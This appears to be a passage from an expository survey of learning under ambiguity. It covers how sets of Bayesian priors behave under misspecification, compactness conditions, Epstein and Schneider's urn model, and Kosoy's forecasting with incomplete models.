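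Ambiguity provably fades if a single hypothesis has the smallest average divergence from the truth, even if that hypothesis is false. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and the agent's hypotheses are ⅓ and ⅔, all its priors come to predict heads with probability ⅔, so the ambiguity disappears but the prediction is wrong.

If the data do not favour one hypothesis, ambiguity can persist. Suppose the agent has the same two hypotheses, and one prior assigns probability ½ to the hypothesis that the chance of heads is ⅔, while another assigns it ¾. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the two hypotheses have equal likelihood after every even number of tosses. The priors then predict heads with probabilities ½ and 7/12, as they did at the start. With independent tosses of a fair coin, the predictions also return to these values infinitely often, with probability 1.

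Compactness of the set of priors matters even with two hypotheses. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either ⅓ or ⅔, the truth is ⅔, and the agent allows every prior that gives both hypotheses positive probability. However many more heads than tails the agent has seen, some prior gave ⅔ so little probability that its posterior for ⅔ is still below 1%. After any number of tosses, the posterior probabilities of ⅔ fill the whole open interval (0, 1), so the agent never learns. If every prior gives each hypothesis at least 10%, then 33 more heads than tails are enough to bring every posterior for ⅔ above 99.9999%.

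If there are infinitely many hypotheses, a compact set of priors is also not enough for the result. Take the drifting hypotheses qₙ and two priors, one with weights 1/(n(n − 1)) and one with weights 2^(−(n−1)). After 10,000 observations, the first posterior has its median near n = 16,000, while the second concentrates near n = 127. Both predictions give about 10% probability to a huge number, but to different ones. The distance between the predictions stays near 0.1, although the probabilities they give to any fixed finite set of numbers converge to the same values.

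Using several priors does not remove the risks of a wrong model. Massari (2020), in *Ambiguity, Robust Statistics, and Raiffa's Critique*, finds that ambiguity-averse rules are more robust to misspecification than expected utility with Bayesian learning, but that an agent who follows them can still choose a sequence of ambiguous acts over risky acts that would have given higher average utility.

### Ambiguity that remains

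*Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) models an agent that does not expect to learn everything. A parameter θ describes what stays the same over time, and a set of likelihoods L describes what may change in ways the agent doesn't understand. In the paper's example, the agent draws one ball from each of a series of urns that hold five balls each. One ball in each urn is a "coin ball", and a single coin toss decides its colour for all the urns. Someone chooses the other four afresh for each urn, including at least one black and one white ball. The chance of drawing black is anything from 0.4 to 0.8 if the coin ball is black, and from 0.2 to 0.6 if it is white.

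Suppose 60% of the draws are black. The coin ball could be black, with two of the other four balls black on average, or it could be white, with three of the others black every time. To choose between such explanations, the agent considers every theory, where a theory is a prior and one likelihood for each past draw. It discards any theory under which the data are less than α times as probable as under the best theory, for some fixed α between 0 and 1. It then updates the prior in each remaining theory by Bayes' rule.

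To compare the two colours, the agent assumes, for each draw, the mix of other balls that makes that draw most likely. A black coin ball then gives black draws probability 0.8 and white draws 0.6, and a white coin ball gives them 0.6 and 0.8. After 60 black and 40 white draws, the likelihood for a black coin ball is (4/3)²⁰, or about 315, times the likelihood for a white one. In the long run, the agent becomes certain that the coin ball is black. Without the test (α = 0), both colours would remain possible forever.

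By the general theorem, if observed frequencies converge and one parameter value θ* explains them best in this sense, then the posterior probability of θ* tends to 1 uniformly across the posteriors the agent retains. For a finite parameter set, this is convergence in total variation. Ambiguity about the next observation remains, because the agent still allows every likelihood in L. In the example, it values a bet paying 1 on black at 0.4 and a bet paying 1 on white at 0.2, however many balls it has seen. Ambiguity can also grow temporarily, since a longer sample allows more explanations.

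Epstein and Schneider assume finitely many possible observations, and this theorem also assumes finitely many parameter values. The initial set of priors and the set of likelihoods are compact, so worst cases exist. Since every likelihood gives every observation positive probability, compactness also provides a common positive lower bound on those probabilities for each parameter value. The theorem also requires that at least one prior gives θ* positive probability, and that all such priors give it at least some fixed positive probability.

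When the urn never changes, there is only one likelihood and the ambiguity vanishes. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity* builds a different model to fit experiments in which people kept violating expected utility theory.

### Forecasts that converge to a set

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) allows the unlearned part of the environment to have any structure. An incomplete model is a convex set of distributions over infinite sequences of observations. For example, a model may contain every distribution in which each second observation repeats the one before it, with no constraint on the others. Given any countable set of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every model in the set that contains the true distribution. In the example, the forecaster eventually assigns each repetition a probability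 close to 1, even if the other observations follow no pattern it could learn.

Convergence here means that the distance between the forecast and the model's conditional distributions, given the observations so far, tends to 0. The distance is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, which compares expectations of bounded payoffs that change gradually from one history to another. Convergence in this metric is weaker than convergence in total variation. Under the usual distance between histories, all continuations of a long history are close to one another, which would make the result trivial, so Kosoy rescales the distance between histories at each step. The choice of scale determines how far ahead the forecasts become reliable.

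The forecast is always a single distribution, so it represents no ambiguity. But the forecast converges only to the set, and may move around within it forever without approaching the truth.

As in logical induction, the forecast sets prices at which a group of gamblers cannot make a net profit, so each gambler's total gain is bounded. For each incomplete model, some gamblers place bets that profit on average if the model is true and the forecast lies outside it. These gamblers' gains would be unbounded if the forecasts kept straying from a true model.

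Kosoy assumes that the possible observations at each step form a compact Polish space. The space of distributions over sequences is then compact, and a fixed-point theorem provides the forecast. If an observation can be any natural number, there may be no such forecast, even approximately. Suppose a gambler always buys a ticket that pays the probability the forecast gave to numbers below x, where x is the number observed. The fair price of this ticket is at most ½, because the first of two independent draws from the same distribution exceeds the second with probability at most ½. But if x is large enough, the ticket pays almost 1. So under every forecast, some observation gives the gambler a profit of almost ½.

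This blocks the proof for such observations, but the theorem may still hold for them. When each model is a single distribution, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem shows that a Bayesian mixture converges to the truth on any Polish space. For incomplete models, writing each number as a string of strokes would restore a finite alphabet, but the forecaster may then keep giving positive probability to a string that never ends, unless one of the true models in its set rules that out.
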